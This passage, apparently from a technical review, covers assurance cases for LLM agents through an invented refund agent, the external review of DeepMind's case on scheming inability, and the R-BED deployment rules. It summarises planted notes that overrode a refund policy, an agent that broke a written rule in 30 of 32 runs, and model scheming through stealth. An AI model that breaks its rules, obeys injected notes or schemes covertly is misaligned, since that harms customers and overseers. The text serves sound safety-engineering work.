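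Assigning numbers to a scale's levels makes it harder to avoid ranking them. AgentStripes gives code a credit of 0.70 and the developer's runs 0.85, though for a payment check of a few lines, a careful reading of the code may be more informative than a handful of runs. Naik and colleagues raise the credit for code to 0.90 for three capabilities that no run could demonstrate, such as fixing the versions of outside software, but not for payment limits.

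Wang and colleagues offer a way to limit claims without ranking the evidence. They ask for the operating conditions and version, what the method changes, how the study measured that change, and the deepest consequence it demonstrated. If any part is missing, they mark the claim as incomplete. Adapted to the retailer's synthetic test, the statement might read: "In the January version of the payment server, the check refused all 2,995 unapproved scripted requests above $500, and the deepest consequence tested was an entry in a stub ledger." The last clause makes clear that the claim does not extend to customers' money.

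Such a statement takes more judgement to write and check than a class label, and it is harder for a program to enforce than a list of forbidden claims. But Krueger and colleagues warn that strict rules that block too many changes can encourage teams to bypass the process, and they have not yet measured how often their own process refuses a good change.

For the refund agent, ceilings are most useful for limiting a claim to the parts of the system that a test included. When two tests address the same claim, their size, directness and quality matter more than their rank on a ladder. The canary release can then support a modest claim about ordinary refunds, while the synthetic test can support a much stronger claim about the check.

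The amount of evidence needed also depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Lin and colleagues distinguish four tiers of authority for software agents: reading and explaining, proposing a change, editing and running tools in a sandbox, and acting on shared or deployed systems. Evidence sufficient for the lowest tier is not enough for the highest. If the retailer's agent only drafted refunds for employees to send, a controlled test of its drafts might be enough for a trial. An agent that pays customers itself also needs evidence about the payment server.

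## Building an assurance case from evidence of different classes

No single test covers the whole refund claim, so a retailer whose agent pays customers directly has to combine several results in one argument.

### The claim and its four subclaims

A vague claim makes the rest of an assurance case hard to judge. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The safety case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose a definition. They also couldn't tell whether "the model" included tools and memory, how widely Google would use it internally, or how long DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold.

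The retailer can avoid these gaps by stating the system, the conditions, the tolerance and the period. Its claim might read: "For version 3 of the refund service, over the next 90 days, at most 0.5% of customers' attempts to get a single refund above $500 without human approval will succeed." At 10 attempts a day, this tolerance allows four or five wrong refunds over the period, or about $5,400 at $1,200 each. The claim covers store credit as well as money, since version 3 sends both through the payment check, but split refunds need a separate claim.

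Bloomfield and Rushby describe an assurance argument as a hierarchy in which each claim rests on narrower subclaims or on evidence. The refund claim has four subclaims:

- **Logic:** the check refuses unapproved requests above $500.
- **Routing:** every refund passes through the check.
- **Use:** the limit holds when real customers try to exceed it.
- **Version:** the system the retailer tested is the one customers meet.

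Each subclaim needs different evidence. Synthetic tests or a proof can support the subclaim about the control's logic. The subclaim about routing needs integration runs and an inspection of permissions. The subclaim about use needs live evidence, and the one about version needs records of what ran in each place.

The table shows a complete case with invented numbers. The retailer writes it after a month of use in which an employee compared every payment with the approval records. For simplicity, each attempt sends at most one payment request. The limits are at 95% confidence.

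| Subclaim | Invented evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 2,995 scripted requests, drawn independently from the expected mix, with none paid | The check fails on at most 0.1% of such requests |
| Routing | 299 attempts in a sealed environment, with no payment missing from the check's log | At most 1% of such attempts bypass the check |
| Routing | An inspection finding that only the payment server can issue money or store credit | No attempt bypasses the check, if the inspection is right |
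| Use | 299 attempts by real customers, with none successful | At most 1% of such attempts succeed |
| Version | Matching content hashes for the code, settings and permissions in the tests and in the shop | The listed items are identical |

An attempt can succeed only if the check wrongly accepts it or the payment bypasses the check, so the retailer can add the limits on these two failures to get a limit on successful attempts. Huang (2026) proves in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* that this is valid even if the failures are related, as long as the retailer also adds the chances that each limit is wrong.

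If the inspection is right, bypasses add nothing and the total is 0.1%, well within the tolerance. If a reviewer rejects the inspection, the total is 1.1% at 90% confidence, which is too high. The live record alone gives a limit of 1%, also too high. The claim therefore depends on the inspection, and running another 2,995 scripted requests would not change that. A reviewer with one day should spend most of it looking for other ways to issue a refund.

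More live use would reduce this dependence. If the first 598 attempts all failed, which would take about 60 days, the live record alone would support the 0.5% limit, assuming that the employee found every wrong payment. Live use also tests the inspection, though it can miss rare routes. If the inspector had overlooked a route used in 3% of attempts, 299 attempts would almost certainly have revealed it, but a route used in 0.3% of attempts would have a 41% chance of going unseen.

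### Replacing the check with a prompt instruction

If the retailer removes the check and relies on the existing sentence in the system prompt, the payment server will pay whatever the agent requests. The wording of the main claim stays the same, but all four subclaims lose support.

The 2,995 scripted requests tested code that no longer runs, so the logic subclaim needs new tests that include the model. The failure rates in *AgentPolicyForge* suggest the results may be much worse.

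To check routing, a script can confirm that the model receives the sentence in every conversation. The inspection is still accurate because only the payment server can issue refunds, but that server no longer enforces a limit.

The 299 live attempts tested the sentence and the check together. The server's log shows how much each contributed. If the check blocked 45 requests, the sentence failed in 15% of attempts, and most of the blocked requests would probably have become payments without the check. In that case, the clean live record is evidence against the new design.

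The version records must now identify the model too, because the effect of the sentence depends on it.

Huang analyzed 456 recorded runs of a customer-service agent from a telecommunications benchmark and found that a written rule did not reliably constrain the agent. The rule prohibited it from restoring a suspended phone line after the customer's contract had ended. In 32 runs the agent received a record showing an ended contract, and in 30 of them it restored the line anyway. The benchmark had scored 22 of those 30 runs as successes because it checked the outcome and not the steps.

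Huang then passed the 30 forbidden calls to a gate, a program that blocks calls that break a rule, and it rejected all of them. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so the counts are weak evidence about current agents, but the difference between asking an agent to follow a rule and enforcing the rule doesn't depend on the model's age.

In Huang's account, the agent with the gate and the agent without it are separate deployments. A deployment includes the model, prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and environment, and a change to any of them may change what happens. The rule holds exactly in the gated deployment if every relevant call passes through the gate and the gate has the right records. That result doesn't support any claim about the ungated deployment.

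Evidence from replayed calls doesn't automatically transfer to a running agent. Huang replayed the forbidden calls without letting the agent continue after a refusal, so there is no evidence about how well the gated agent would follow the other 19 rules. A refused agent might try another tool. A retailer that adds a control should therefore rerun the whole agent, even if the control is simple.

### From a test result to a claim

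A result from one deployment can support a claim about another if somebody explains why the differences between them don't matter. The table lists the four matches that Richard and colleagues require. For each one, it shows how the retailer might argue that its scripted tests meet the requirement, and a doubt that could defeat the argument.

| What has to match | The retailer's reason | A doubt that could defeat it |
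|---|---|---|
| Tested item | The code has the same hash in the test and in the shop | A setting outside the code raises the limit in the shop |
| Conditions | The stub approval service copies the real one's replies and delays | The real service sometimes returns an old approval |
| Sampled cases | The requests follow last quarter's mix | Customers have begun to ask for refunds in pounds |
| Measure | The tester reads the ledger, not the agent's reply | The ledger shows the requested amount, not the amount paid |

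Bloomfield and Rushby warn that these conditions are hard to meet even when the target is only one failure in a thousand. The engineer must also show that the future will resemble the past. For example, a check might work for a month and then fail when its log fills the disk. Sending 2,995 quick requests to a fresh server would not reveal that failure.

The retailer can more easily argue that test results will hold in real conversations for the payment check than for the prompt, because most differences between test and real conversations can't affect the check.

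In safety engineering, a defeater is a doubt that could break a step in the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 to produce arguments in which no credible remaining doubt could change the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues used this method to work through every step of DeepMind's argument and attach the defeaters they found to the steps they affected.

The retailer could remove the doubt about settings by comparing the settings files, and the doubt about pounds by adding foreign refunds to its tests and fixing any fault they reveal. It might be unable to rule out an old approval from a service it doesn't control. Somebody then has to assess, disclose and accept the risk from that residual doubt. Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind had openly identified several defeaters to its own case, but had neither estimated the risks they left nor explained why those risks were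 acceptable.

Assurance 2.0 also uses "theories", reusable explanations of why an assurance method works and when it applies. The zero-failure formula could be one. A case that used it would then have to show that the formula's conditions held, instead of just quoting the limit it gives.

Huang records gaps in a ledger that marks each requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed, and gives the reason. The ledger distinguishes checks that nobody ran from checks that ran and found nothing, which can look the same in a summary. In the telecommunications study, no method flagged 49 of the 456 runs. Huang doesn't count those runs as compliant, because each method detects only its own kind of failure.

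### How reviewers weighed DeepMind's evidence

In its safety case, DeepMind first argued that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

Barrett and colleagues looked for cases of severe harm that required no stealth. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. These cases weaken DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but both were accidents, so they don't show that a saboteur could do the same unnoticed.

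The reviewers asked whether each test result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They considered whether the tasks measured the right ability, whether the model clearly performed badly, and whether it would also perform badly in real use. They judged that the results gave moderate support to the claim that the model didn't reliably show great stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. The awareness tests also supported the claim about the tasks more strongly than the claim about deployment.

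Much of the support was therefore lost between the test and its intended use. The same could happen with the retailer's prompt tests, even if each one was well designed.

Barrett and colleagues didn't publish numerical scores, because the judgements were subjective and the tests overlapped. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found that doing so forced them to examine it carefully, but that the outputs were not directly useful. Their assessment seems fair, since such scores can make rough estimates look more precise than they are.

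The review has limits. The team had little contact with DeepMind and couldn't establish whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it only as research. They judged it by the standards for a release decision, which may be stricter than DeepMind intended. Bloomfield was also one of the reviewers, so the review is not an independent test of Assurance 2.0. Barrett and colleagues praise DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, without which they could not have found these problems.

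### Combining evidence that shares a weakness

The reviewers objected that DeepMind's stealth tests were less independent than a reader might assume from their number. Evidence from different classes can have the same problem. If the retailer's payment check, test ledger and live monitor all ignore the currency of a refund, the synthetic test, integration run and live record could all be clean and still hide the same fault.

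Huang measured this kind of overlap. The benchmark's scoring program marked 231 of the 456 runs as failures, and an alarm trained on those scores flagged 161 of those 231. If the two had been independent, about 93 runs would have had both marks. This agreement isn't independent confirmation, because the alarm shared the scoring program's blind spot and detected none of the 30 forbidden restorations. Huang therefore treats sources that share labels as a single source of evidence.

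The same caution applies when a retailer relies on two controls and harm requires both to fail. If one control fails on a share p of attempts and the other on a share q, the chance that both fail on the same attempt lies within these limits:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p, q)

The joint failure rate reaches its upper limit when every attempt that defeats the stronger control also defeats the weaker one. The lower limit is zero unless the two failure rates add up to more than 100%. If the controls fail on 70% and 60% of attempts, they must both fail on at least 30%, because the first control stops only 30% of attempts and the second fails on 60%.

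The prompt fails on 10% of attacks and the screening model fails on 20%, so the share of attacks that gets past both could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. Without evidence that the two fail independently, or a test of them together, the retailer can claim no more for the pair than for the prompt alone. Srivastava suggests that evidence of independence should cover separate code, data, suppliers and causes of failure.

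Good results for separate components may not carry over to the assembled system. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker combined two models and obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time, although each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The attacker chose how to combine the models, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary systems. But the experiment shows why a buyer can't certify two agents separately and assume that the pair is safe.

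### When results disagree

Suppose the retailer has its 2,995 clean scripted tests and 299 clean live attempts, and the next customer gets $1,200 without approval. Pooling the results as one failure in 3,295 trials, or 0.03%, would be wrong because the scripted requests tested only the check, while the live attempts tested the whole service. The live record now has one failure in 300 attempts, which gives an upper limit of about 1.6%, and the claim of at most 0.5% no longer has live support.

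The results don't necessarily contradict each other. If the check really failed on 0.1% of requests, the retailer would have a 26% chance of seeing at least one failure in 300. The statistics can't show whether the scripted tests were faulty, so the retailer has to investigate the payment.

The four subclaims help locate the fault. If the payment is missing from the check's log, the routing subclaim has failed. If the log shows that the check accepted the request, either its logic is wrong or the tester didn't sample that kind of request. If the hashes differ, the retailer may have tested different software. Each fault requires a different repair and undermines a different part of the evidence.

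Bloomfield and Rushby describe how aviation handles such failures. Airlines report incidents, investigators look for causes, and the US regulator can order repairs or ground a fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Even a minor failure may be a warning of a serious one. Bloomfield and Rushby also cite a statistical model in which, under plausible assumptions, finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-run safety even if the fleet keeps flying and some repairs are imperfect. A live failure therefore doesn't always require a shutdown. The retailer could have an employee release every refund above $500 until it understands the cause.

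The claim that a repair works needs its own evidence. For severe or irreversible harm, Srivastava requires someone outside the repair team to verify the repair. The organisation must also change its evaluation, for example by adding the customer's request to the scripted tests.

An integration test can also fail while the live record is clean. The record may be clean only because no customer has tried the same thing. The retailer should treat the failure as valid unless it can identify a difference between the test and the shop that explains the different results.

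### Deciding while evidence is missing

Whoever approves the first release has to decide without live evidence, because none exists yet. Srivastava's proposed method, R-BED, gives each claim one of four statuses: supported within stated limits, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. Under R-BED, an unresolved claim does not count as safe.

The five possible decisions are to deploy, restrict, escalate to a higher authority, remediate or stop. R-BED has eight rules for deployment. The third and fourth apply only to full deployment:

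1. A named person has authorised the deployment, with a date and an expiry.
2. The authorisation record lists what would invalidate the decision and how monitoring would detect it.
3. No important claim is refuted, no absolute prohibition is refuted or unresolved, and the team set its thresholds before testing.
4. No claim about a severe or irreversible harm is unresolved.
5. A restricted deployment has limits on its scope, exposure, duration and users. If a claim about severe or irreversible harm is refuted or unresolved, a proven control outside the model must also block that route to harm.
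6. A control counts only if there is evidence that it works, and limits on the system's authority must act outside the model.
7. For severe or irreversible harm, some evidence must come from outside the team that built or runs the system. The approver must be separate from the evaluators and the business owners, and the record must cite any specialist security and privacy assessments that apply.
8. The remaining risk appears as an upper limit or as an admission that no estimate exists, never as an unstated zero.

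The prompt-only version of the refund service breaks the sixth rule regardless of its test results. The rule is reasonable for $1,200 refunds but seems too strict for a $20 voucher, as does the AgentStripes cap on prompts.

Srivastava applies the rules to the invented refund agent whose forced refunds illustrated the zero-failure bound. After the team adds a server-side check and an independent reviewer retests it, the four claims stand as follows.

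| Claim | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A planted note cannot override the refund policy | 3 of 20 notes produced an over-limit request | Refuted, though the check contains it |
| The server rejects over-limit refunds | 0 of 60 forced refunds went through | Supported for a pilot |
| No unauthorised refund is completed | No evidence from realistic use | Unresolved |
| The agent reveals account data only to its owner | 0 of 60 forced disclosures succeeded | Supported for a pilot |

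The unresolved claim is an absolute prohibition, so the third rule blocks full deployment. The owners may run a restricted pilot on 5% of support tickets for 30 days. The 5% cap limits how many customers a failure could affect, but the protection comes from two server-side controls, one over refunds and one over account data. The account-data route also has to satisfy the stricter rules because a leak is irreversible.

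This is a sensible decision, but the pilot may not resolve much. If Srivastava's agent received attempts at the same rate as the retailer's, 5% of tickets over 30 days would contain about 15. Even if all of them failed, the upper limit on the success rate would be 18%. Srivastava also claims that something never happens, which no finite number of clean refunds can prove, and doesn't say how much evidence would resolve the claim. A stated tolerance, like the retailer's 0.5%, avoids this problem.

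### When evidence expires

A test result describes the configuration tested. R-BED therefore keeps a register that lists each piece of evidence with its date, owner, test conditions, review date and exact configuration, including the model, prompts, tools, permissions, memory and controls. Each entry also lists the components the evidence depends on and how critical each one is. When a component changes, a default table gives the effect on the evidence.

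| Dependence on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. Evidence that needs a retest can support the existing authorisation until a deadline, but not a new decision. When evidence becomes invalid, the claim that relied on it becomes unresolved again. An authorisation can't outlast the hard expiry of any evidence it depends on.

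The retailer's scripted tests depend on the payment code, not the model, so they remain valid when the supplier updates the model. The routing evidence depends on the agent's tools and permissions, so adding a tool that can issue gift cards would invalidate it. The 2,995 scripted results would still be valid, but the main claim would be unsupported.

The table is only as accurate as the dependencies people enter. In Srivastava's example, a major change to the model invalidates the evidence that the server rejects over-limit refunds. That seems too cautious, since the server's check is supposed to work regardless of the model. Srivastava calls the entries illustrative assumptions.

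The default effects may be too lenient for a prompt. Somebody could classify a one-sentence edit as a patch, which requires only a review. But in Leong's deletion tests, a short instruction nearly always stopped GPT-4.1-mini, while a longer one never did. A retailer that relies on a prompt should therefore treat any change to the prompt's wording as major. Srivastava allows organisations to tighten the table, and admits that it doesn't account for many small patches adding up.

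Evidence can also go out of date without a declared change. Richard and colleagues describe a military system that passes its picture of events from one watch officer to the next without distinguishing its own inferences from observations. Its behaviour changes as these inferences accumulate, but nothing triggers a new test. A refund agent could have the same problem if it remembered that a manager once approved a large refund and treated this as standing permission.

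One proposed remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the tested system and regularly give it a sample of live inputs. If its decisions increasingly differ from those of the deployed system, accumulated memory may be the cause. A fixed expiry date is a cruder safeguard that works even if nobody notices a change. R-BED's default is 90 days, with monthly retests of controls, for the risks that need the closest monitoring, and a year for the least urgent. Srivastava presents these periods as illustrations without data behind them.

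A developer may also be working towards the changes that would invalidate its own case. Barrett and colleagues point out that situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth make a model more useful, so DeepMind has reason to improve them. They recommend that such a case state in advance what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

### Box-ticking and the search for confirming evidence

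A register of evidence and eight rules could make a safety case more likely to become a paperwork exercise, because they give people more requirements to check off. Srivastava acknowledges that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor.

Bowen and others raise a related objection, that a developer needs only one compelling safety case, after which "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues reply that this misreads British military practice, where evaluation continues until a system leaves service. They are probably right about how the method should work. But a company can follow it badly, as the Nimrod review showed, so the objection still applies to companies that write a case once and file it. Expiry dates help a little, because somebody has to look again when an authorisation lapses.

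The other main worry is bias. An employee whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and the employer may want that conclusion too. To counter this, Barrett and colleagues set out to show that DeepMind's system was not safe to deploy. They recommend that reviewers list the risks and the weakest parts of an argument before reading the developer's assessment, and work alone before meeting as a group.

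They also wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments against parts of the safety case. In these, they challenged DeepMind's reliance on its evaluations, on human oversight, and on evidence about the product without evidence about the organisation that built it. The retailer could ask an employee from another team to argue that "a customer can get more than $500 without approval". That employee would have a reason to try a forged approval field, an old approval, a refund in pounds and every tool that can issue something of value. Each idea would become either a new test or a recorded defeater.

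Some AI researchers would go further and require a separate risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence has already reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. A counter-case only challenges particular steps in an argument, so it doesn't have to prove that the whole system is unsafe.

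Outside review also takes time. Six people spent about four person-months on DeepMind's case, for a single round of comments. That is little effort for a model that might cause severe harm, but far too much for a refund limit with a tolerated loss of $5,400. The retailer's case could fit on two pages, and one colleague could look for flaws in it.

One sign that an assurance case is useful is that writing it leads the team to change something. Srivastava proposes to test whether completing an R-BED record leads teams to change at least one decision or safeguard, but nobody has yet run that study. The retailer's history suggests how writing a case might have led to a change. To record in March that every refund passes through the payment check, someone would have had to list the agent's tools, and the list would have included the new store-credit tool.
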